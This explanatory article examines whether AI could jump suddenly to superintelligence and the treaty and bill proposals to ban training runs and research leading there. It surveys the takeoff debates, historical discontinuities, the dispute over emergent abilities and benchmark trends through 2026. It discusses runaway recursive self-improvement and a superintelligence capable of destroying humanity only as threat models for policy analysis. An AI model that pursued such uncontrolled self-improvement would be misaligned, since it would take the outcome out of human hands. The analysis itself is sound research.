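# The sudden transition from narrow AI to superintelligence, and proposals to ban its precursors

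## What is meant by a sudden jump to superintelligence and by its precursors?

A sudden jump to superintelligence is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from limited systems to systems far beyond human ability too quickly for anyone to react. The worry behind it is old. In the Future of Humanity Institute's 2020 interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, said that early figures such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good already suspected that people would find very advanced machines hard to control, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed this suspicion into detailed arguments from the mid-2000s.

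*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek to ban superintelligent AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also forbid many of the steps that lead to it. Supporters and critics of such bans often use the same words for different things, so this section first defines the terms.

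### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is competent at one or a few kinds of task. For example, AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and AlphaGo plays the board game Go. AlphaGo beats every human player but is still narrow because it only plays Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

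Researchers define AGI and superintelligence differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, but their threshold for superintelligence (ASI) is very high. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need at most a tenth of the time. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical domains, including scientific creativity and social skills. The further above AGI the threshold for superintelligence is set, the longer the transition lasts,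 so two people can watch the same progress and disagree about whether the transition was short.

Today's general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fit neither "narrow AI" nor "AGI" well. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, alongside Siri and Alexa. The ordinary meaning of "narrow" hardly fits a model that writes prose, programs computers and solves mathematical problems. But the same article describes a "jagged" profile, strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge and weak in long-term memory storage and speed. *A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 and found many core abilities missing. Those results are now out of date, but the unevenness remains. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a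 new OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

Commercial interest makes the label even less clear. OpenAI declared "the AGI era" when it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, but Australian specialists disputed the claim (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition, and that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models and come to include the models' latest features. Genewein and colleagues give the fairest short description of current models, which is that they are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

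### Training, running and compute

A modern AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the result, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next result. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from huge collections of data, and follow it with post-training, which adapts the model to particular uses. Running the model on a new question, called inference, does not change its parameters, so a user who gets a better answer by writing a better prompt has not trained the model.

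Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A thousand H100s at full speed would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁴ operations and nearly four months to perform 10²⁵. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their peak.

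Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it cuts the requirement to about a third each year. They multiply that factor of 3 by yearly gains in hardware (1.5) and in spending on it (2.5) to get 11.25, then round down to tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. Each factor is uncertain, and the product is more uncertain still. But compute has grown at a fairly steady rate for a decade, so it is a good example of growth that is very fast without being sudden.

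### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes "fast" from "discontinuous" takeoff, though writers on the subject often treat the two words as synonyms. Speed is how much capability grows in a given time. Continuity is whether the growth follows a pattern that observers could have projected forward. A discontinuity is progress that departs sharply and unexpectedly upward from the earlier trend.

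Three invented series show the difference. Each gives a system's score on the same scale, once a year.

| Year | Slow and smooth | Fast and smooth | With a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 80 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 160 | 43 |
| 5 | 15 | 320 | 44 |

The doubling series climbs highest by far, but anyone who had seen 10, 20 and 40 could have predicted 80. No one could have predicted the fifth reading of the series with a break from its first four, even though that series reaches only 44. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. The step from 13 to 43 is thirty points in a series that had gained one point a year, so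 it counts as thirty years. The real example on that page, a jump in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, is much smaller, at a bit over five years.

This measure depends on the curve the observer draws. Someone who has seen only the readings 10 and 20 and expects a straight line will forecast 30 and 40. If the next readings are actually 40 and 80, they will look like breaks to that person but not to someone who expected doubling. AI Impacts acknowledges that extrapolation takes judgement.

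Growth whose rate keeps rising is harder to classify. Ability might double in a year, then in a month, then in a week. AI Impacts says that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but that it could look much like one to the people living through it.

Anyone who hopes to intervene can see fast, smooth growth coming but has little time to act. In the doubling series, the score is easy to forecast, but it rises from 80 to 320 in only two years. A break comes without warning, though there may be plenty of time to respond afterwards. If the dangerous score were 60, the third series would still take seventeen years to reach it after jumping to 43.

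### Before general ability or after it

A break could also come at different points on the way to superintelligence, and Garfinkel (2020) coined two terms for this in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. "Sudden emergence" is a jump from systems of little consequence to general ability, which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* paraphrases as a discontinuity to AGI. "Explosive aftermath" is extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists, which Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* calls a discontinuity from AGI. People who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which of the two they mean.

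In the Future of Humanity Institute interview, Garfinkel described sudden emergence using a scenario he called the "brain in a box", a phrase borrowed from Yudkowsky. For years, AI consists of narrow applications such as self-driving cars and software that reads medical images, and the world changes little. Then, within a day or perhaps a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person in most respects. Whether that system would go on to become superintelligent is a separate question. It might do so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Garfinkel complained that the classic writings argued at length for this intelligence explosion but treated the jump before it almost as a background assumption.

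Garfinkel offered an alternative called "smooth expansion". In this scenario, AI systems can do more of the tasks that people do each year, and individual systems become more general and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already far outperforms people at most tasks, and many other powerful systems exist. He also mentioned his colleague Eric Drexler's view that specialised systems might keep doing most of the work, so that very general ones never play a large part. Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump of the classic kind below 10 per cent, a number he called "somewhat made up". He gave at least a one in three chance that the pace of change would eventually become radically faster, as today's is compared with that of a few centuries ago, but he expected the acceleration to be fairly smooth.

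Developments since 2020 support his case against sudden emergence. General-purpose models became broad and widely used before people agreed that AGI had arrived, so a jump to human-level generality would no longer start from inconsequential narrow systems. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, which is consistent with smooth expansion. None of this rules out an explosive aftermath, because a gradual climb to general ability could still end in an explosion.

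### The argument for prohibition

The case for banning the steps toward superintelligence rests on four premises. None of them is common ground.

1. The transition to superintelligence may be abrupt. AI Impacts disputes this, having found no convincing reason to expect a large discontinuity in AI above the extremely low base rate for all technologies.
2. An abrupt transition leaves no time to respond once it has begun. Garfinkel disputes this where "abrupt" means fast but smooth, since he thinks that people can adapt to a pace that rises gradually.
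3. Prohibition must therefore reach earlier steps, because a ban on the finished system alone would come too late. OpenAI takes another line: according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it has described raising limits on capability gradually as safety techniques improve.
4. The costs of prohibiting those steps are worth bearing. Critics cited in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* object that slower development could weaken American competitiveness, and the Trump administration has rejected what it regards as overly burdensome regulation.

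Because the opening premise is worded with "may", someone who shares Garfinkel's estimate of less than 10 per cent can still accept the whole argument if the outcome is bad enough. Most of the dispute is then about the drawbacks of a ban. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Yudkowsky's debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the contrast behind the premise about response time. In a gradual takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board, whereas in a sudden one they get little warning.

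### What counts as a precursor

A precursor is a development short of superintelligence that a proposal would ban because it leads there, such as a very large training run or research into more efficient training methods. The term comes from the draft treaty, which defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk that someone creates superintelligence. These include both the final step and "precursor steps".

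The drafters' notes cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemical weapons and their precursors. The parallel is imperfect, because chemists know which substances yield which weapon, whereas nobody can say which training run would yield superintelligence. The draft requires states to refrain from activities that materially advance toward ASI "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". This reasoning would apply even to the smooth doubling series, so long as nobody knew whether the dangerous score was 80 or 8,000. Showing that progress will be smooth would therefore remove one reason for banning precursors, but not this one.

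Superintelligence is also hard to define in law, which is another argument for restricting its precursors. The draft treaty describes it as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that. The American bill that The Standard describes covers AI that outperforms people at mental work in most fields, as well as AI that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also put limits on any system that might help somebody build one. As TechRadar points out, regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad range of abilities becomes unacceptable. Training compute is easier to police because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. The draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains above its compute limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

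A limit on compute alone is not enough, though, because better algorithms reduce the compute an ability requires. If the requirement falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take less than 4 × 10²³ in three years. The draft therefore also counts research on methods as a precursor. Its drafters considered a milder course, in which states would first build the capacity to halt AI research and use it only later. They advise against this because they are not confident the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. They also write that many of the limits in the text are guesses that need further study.

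## Why might ability jump when an AI becomes general?

The case for banning precursors to superintelligence starts from the premise that the transition may be abrupt. One reason it might be is that a single final improvement could turn a collection of limited skills into a mind that can learn almost anything. In late 2008, Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, already a leading voice on AI risk, debated in a long series of blog posts how quickly such a mind could then improve itself. They called rapid self-improvement "foom". Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing that progress would be gradual. Both disputes relied on a few comparisons, with human evolution, machines missing a part and nuclear reactions, and on how often other technologies have improved suddenly.

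### The comparison with apes

Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, yet only humans have travelled to the moon. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The main anatomical difference is that a human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, but a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the same can probably happen with AIs.

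Yudkowsky was more cautious in 2008. In a passage reprinted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, and compared this to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

AI developers can enlarge a model much faster than evolution enlarged the brain. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* puts GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, on an unofficial estimate, at about 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, or about five successive fourfold enlargements. The ape comparison implies only that some enlargement might produce a leap like the one from ape to human, not that each should. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows which one would, or whether size alone would be enough. The argument is therefore hard to refute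 but nearly useless for predicting when a jump would come.

Christiano replies that natural selection did not favour technology, science or the accumulation of culture in chimpanzees. Their survival depends on other things, so a simple change that would have made them far better engineers could go unused for millions of years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his concession that the comparison would be worrying if selection had mainly favoured technological aptitude, because it would suggest that tripling the compute and adding a little tuning could radically expand an AI's power. But AI developers do aim at useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. AI Impacts adds that selection for human-like success would probably have produced, at some point, animals with chimp-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat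 less capable.

AI Impacts also doubts that brain size explains enough of human success for the comparison to hold. Humans may owe their success less to clever individuals than to groups that share what they learn, above all through language. No single person could work out from scratch how to build a rocket. In the 2008 debate, Hanson pointed out that humans kept their lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees, as a separate species, could not acquire the innovations in human brains. Human groups, however, constantly copy one another. If AI developers do too, one that makes an important discovery will lose much of its lead. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this, writing that language or science may have been the threshold for our ancestors, but that AIs have had some knowledge of both from the start.

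Yudkowsky did not accept Christiano's reply when the two debated in 2021. He argued that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also design spaceships. Whatever selection favoured, a modest change to an ape's brain brought ability in a huge range of new fields, so such changes exist and AI researchers might come across one. The dispute is then about whether people looking for useful improvements would miss a simple and powerful one until late. AI Impacts thinks they are unlikely to miss one that comes from size alone, because if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it before they reached AGI. It is less clear whether they would miss a change in design. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, calls its own arguments speculative, and they moved its author only slightly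 towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### The missing piece

Human intelligence may also depend on several faculties that each had to be good enough before the whole could work. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AI could be similar. A system might know a great deal of language and mathematics but have a poor long-term memory, and become far more capable once somebody fixes the memory. They say that any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, that anyone who attributes a sudden leap to a final set of changes must face the question of what those changes were, and seventeen years later he and Soares could still only list candidates.

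Hanson saw minds as messy things with many parts, which people improve through many small innovations. If no part contributes very much, adding the last one cannot transform the whole. Others expect intelligence to rest on one simple algorithm that somebody could discover in a single step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused a jump.

Christiano (2018) argued more generally in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the full version. The slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, raising growth and military power almost as much as the full version would.

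*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that guns improved gradually, even though many of the inventions behind them appeared suddenly, because a gun that lacked the latest invention still worked. The arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. The essay gives two kinds of exception. Powered flight came suddenly, largely because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Nuclear weapons came suddenly despite an enormous effort, because a bomb with one essential part missing does not explode at all. AGI would be so valuable that neglect is unlikely, so the missing-piece argument holds only if general intelligence, like the bomb, does not work at all when one essential part is missing.

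Yudkowsky thinks ability may jump when an AI becomes general. In 2021 he objected that Christiano was confusing how much of a technology exists with how much it can do. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed. There was also no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. On this view, a slightly worse AGI will exist first, but it may do little that anybody notices.

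AI Impacts answers this with an economic argument. Suppose that guns were a hundred times more useful with bullets travelling just over 500 metres per second than just under. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The new gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so its value for money would hardly jump, even if its bullet speed did. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and what they will gain by crossing it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows this for AI, investment cannot smooth the jump in advance.

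*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reduces the disagreement to the case of an imagined AI that perceives well, understands language, builds on what it has learned and finds new kinds of action to take, but manages its own thinking badly. Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable. Researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would expect it to fall far short of a system with all five abilities. The essay's author leans towards Christiano but is unsure how much to trust that intuition.

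### The self-sustaining threshold

A process can also start to behave very differently without gaining any new part. In a nuclear pile, a splitting atom releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms, which release more. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* stays constant, *N* neutrons become *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. A million neutrons with a *k* of 0.999 dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations. With a *k* of 1.001, they multiply to about 22 billion. Adding a little more uranium can move a pile from the first case to the second without changing the underlying physics.

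According to *Why AI may not foom*, Yudkowsky repeatedly alluded to this chain-reaction model in his debate with Hanson, with improvements in place of neutrons. Progress fizzles out if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to less than one more, and builds on itself if the average is more than one. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improvement would therefore either stop quickly or run away, and that a gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

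This describes what would happen on either side of the threshold, but not how quickly AI would cross it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts that an AI better than people at every relevant task would improve very rapidly. But the pace might leap when such an AI arrived, or it might already have been rising for years as weaker AIs took over more of the research. As Garfinkel complained, the classic writings largely assumed the jump that precedes the explosion. Christiano expects AIs that are mediocre at improving themselves to come before any that are great at it. Yudkowsky replied that they might come only a month before, or an hour.

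A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself once *k*, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the last, reaches one. At a *k* of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double, but this can happen quickly because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement took a month, the same factor would mean a doubling every 58 years, and crossing the threshold would hardly be noticeable. A factor of 2 would mean a doubling every month. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a sudden change only if the factor soon rises well above one or the rounds are very short. AI Impacts notes that self-reinforcing processes are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects AI improvement to do so needs a specific reason.

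Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and that this would be fatal whether it happened slowly or suddenly. They argue that thresholds make it dangerous to wait for AI to match people at everything before acting. Someone who rejects all three comparisons could still accept their conclusion about superintelligence, but would have less reason to hurry.

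### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examines how often technologies have made sudden leaps. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers looked for cases likely to contain a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people, so the trends are not a random sample. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

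For each case, the researchers chose something measurable with historical records, settled on a past rate of progress and worked out how many years early each new figure had arrived. Suppose a figure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and has now reached 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers call a discontinuity of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred large. They call one "robust" if they judged that it had clearly left the earlier trend.

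They found 39 large discontinuities but considered only 14 robust, mostly because the earlier trend was too unclear in the other cases. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, and ten events produced them.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known of the ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares explosives with an equal weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts estimates that this single step equalled roughly seven thousand years of progress. Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, mentions several possible causes, including a newly discovered source of energy, a huge investment and the critical mass that a chain reaction requires.

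The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until one of them could fly the whole distance. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

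An AI that lacked one ability needed for a job could follow the same course. It might improve for years at everything else and contribute little, then surpass people soon after gaining the missing ability. The flight also shows that a jump in one measure can be predictable from another. Anyone who charted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the Atlantic record, and Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles.

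### What the historical record can say about AI

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 per cent, which AI Impacts treats as something like an upper limit for technology in general, since its researchers went looking for jumps. It is not an estimate of the chance that AI will jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes a wider sample of 50 technologies and finds "big" discontinuities in 12. Its author guesses that about a third would survive closer study, which leaves four in 50, or 8 per cent. A reader who replied to the essay found this reasonable but possibly too high. The chance also depends on the period considered. Each trend in the AI Impacts study had on average 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year, which gives about a 2 per cent chance of one in a given trend over twenty years.

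Whether a jump appears also depends on what people measure. Large discontinuities, robust or not, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons brought a leap in explosive power per unit of weight but no clear leap in value for money. This pattern supports Christiano's view that the abilities people care about will improve steadily, though six trends are too few to show much.

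A hundred years of progress is also too high a threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a jump worth five years of progress would equal a 100,000-fold increase, yet AI Impacts would not count it as even moderate. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore little reassurance about smaller ones that could still overwhelm any attempt to respond.

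We also can't tell from a base rate whether general intelligence is more like a gun or a nuclear bomb. The base rate gives a low starting estimate of the chance of a sudden jump, and a good argument about how intelligence works could raise it. AI Impacts has not found such an argument. But Grace wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden takeoff a substantial chance. Her doubt is reasonable, and it applies to both sides, since neither can yet say how an AGI would work.

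### What each side would have expected to see before AGI

Christiano made his view testable. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything in modern history. Daniel Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output for the same pattern, in which each doubling follows another that took no more than four times as long. He found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, when the figures are very sparse, and one seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture. A takeoff that broke this pattern would therefore have almost no precedent in recorded history.

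*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently his, raises this to between 40 and 50 per cent, though mostly for cases that would only just fail the test for a slow takeoff, which is that the economy completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling begins. The comment shows why the margin can be so small with an example in which AI can replace human workers completely and its output triples every year. Four years before AI output equals human output, it is only 1/81 as large, and the total is about 1.01 units. The total almost doubles over those four years, to two units, and a little ordinary growth would complete the doubling. A year later the total is four units, so the economy has doubled in a year. If AI output grew tenfold each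 year instead, the one-year doubling would begin before the four-year doubling was complete, even though AI had never departed from its trend.

World output could thus double suddenly without any jump in ability. But according to the same comment, people and AIs working together may produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Another participant in the discussion thinks this effect is small enough to ignore.

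Yudkowsky would have expected few signs in the economy. In 2021 he predicted that world output would stay close to its trend until the end, because regulation and slow adoption would keep even impressive AI from changing much. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time if approval still took months. He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. He and Soares accept that scores on technical tests can rise smoothly right up to a threshold, so steady gains would not have surprised them.

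On Christiano's view, weaker systems would have transformed the economy before AGI arrived, and several developers would probably have had comparable ones. The comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives rough figures for judging whether a takeoff is slow by his test. If yearly revenue from AI reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, the takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how investors valued future AI.

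## Has AI progress so far come in jumps?

The debate about sudden AI progress can now draw on the record of language models instead of relying on comparisons with apes, guns and bombs. The models have improved steadily on broad measures, and faster since 2024, but their scores on some individual tests have risen from almost zero to nearly perfect in about a year.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

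In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. An ability counted as "emergent" if models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. Tests on small models would give no hint of such an ability, so a developer who trained a somewhat larger model might get one nobody had predicted.

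Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring might have produced these jumps. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake makes the result wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
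|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount from row to row, but the first increase adds about one percentage point to the success rate and the last adds 49. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such jumps disappeared when they used smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigned to each correct word or part of a word.

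A jump explained this way can still matter. One wrong line can make a program useless, so all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. Someone who needs all ten steps to be correct would see a tool go from nearly always failing to usually working, though anyone who had tracked its accuracy per step could have predicted the change.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers test a model in several ways before claiming that an ability has emerged. They should use a continuous score instead of exact-match scoring where they can, vary the wording of the questions, and remove any worked examples from them. They should also look inside the model for signs of progress that precede the visible jump.

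### Which jumps survive a change of measure

Some jumps remain even when abilities are measured with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and found that some abilities appear only below a certain loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". A model can therefore improve smoothly at predicting text while a particular ability appears at a threshold.

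*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to add, using different random seeds, which set the arbitrary choices made at the start of training. They tested how well the models handled numbers of unfamiliar length, and the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single part of the correct answer. If larger models land in the good cluster more often, the average over many training runs will rise smoothly with size, even though each model either learns the skill or doesn't. A developer who can afford only one very large run would still face a jump.

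*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. The paper presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation within the models. But these were small models partway through training, so the result provides little evidence about whether capabilities will jump from one generation of commercial models to the next.

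Progress looks smoother in larger comparisons. A re-analysis described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 1,186 models on six standard tests (benchmarks) and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had reported. Pooling so many models could hide jumps that occur at different model sizes, but the results show that any such jumps do not coincide to produce one large jump across the field. The clearest remaining examples of jumps involve particular skills in particular models.

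### The broad trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. Models without this feature gained only six points a year.

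The series comes closest to a break with the arrival of reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, 6.6 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set less than three months earlier. At the older rate of six points a year, that gain would have taken about thirteen months, so it came roughly ten months early. The estimate is rough because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138. From the full version of o1 in December 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each new record beat the last by at most 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate.

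The acceleration may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI checked four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, all centred on programming and mathematics, but not on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

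METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but later estimates are closer to four months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months by eight. The pace has clearly risen, but the horizon has grown over a long series of models, without a leap at any one of them.

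METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the estimate depends on a handful of failures, so an apparent leap or stall may be chance. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued beyond the old limit.

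### A faster pace at one company

A further acceleration may already have begun, at least at Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

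METR attributes most of this to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but the evidence is hard to check because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

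Epoch's scores for Anthropic's public models show a similar change. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 a year until June 2026. Part of the faster rise was catching up, because Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5 at the start of that period and held the record by the end. One company's progress can speed up sharply while the industry record rises at a nearly steady rate.

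The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that internal models show continuing acceleration. The public models alone could be read as showing a single step up, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace, but thezvi thinks the internal models rule this out. Secrecy can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If it releases only the last, the public will see one large improvement where the company saw three smaller ones.

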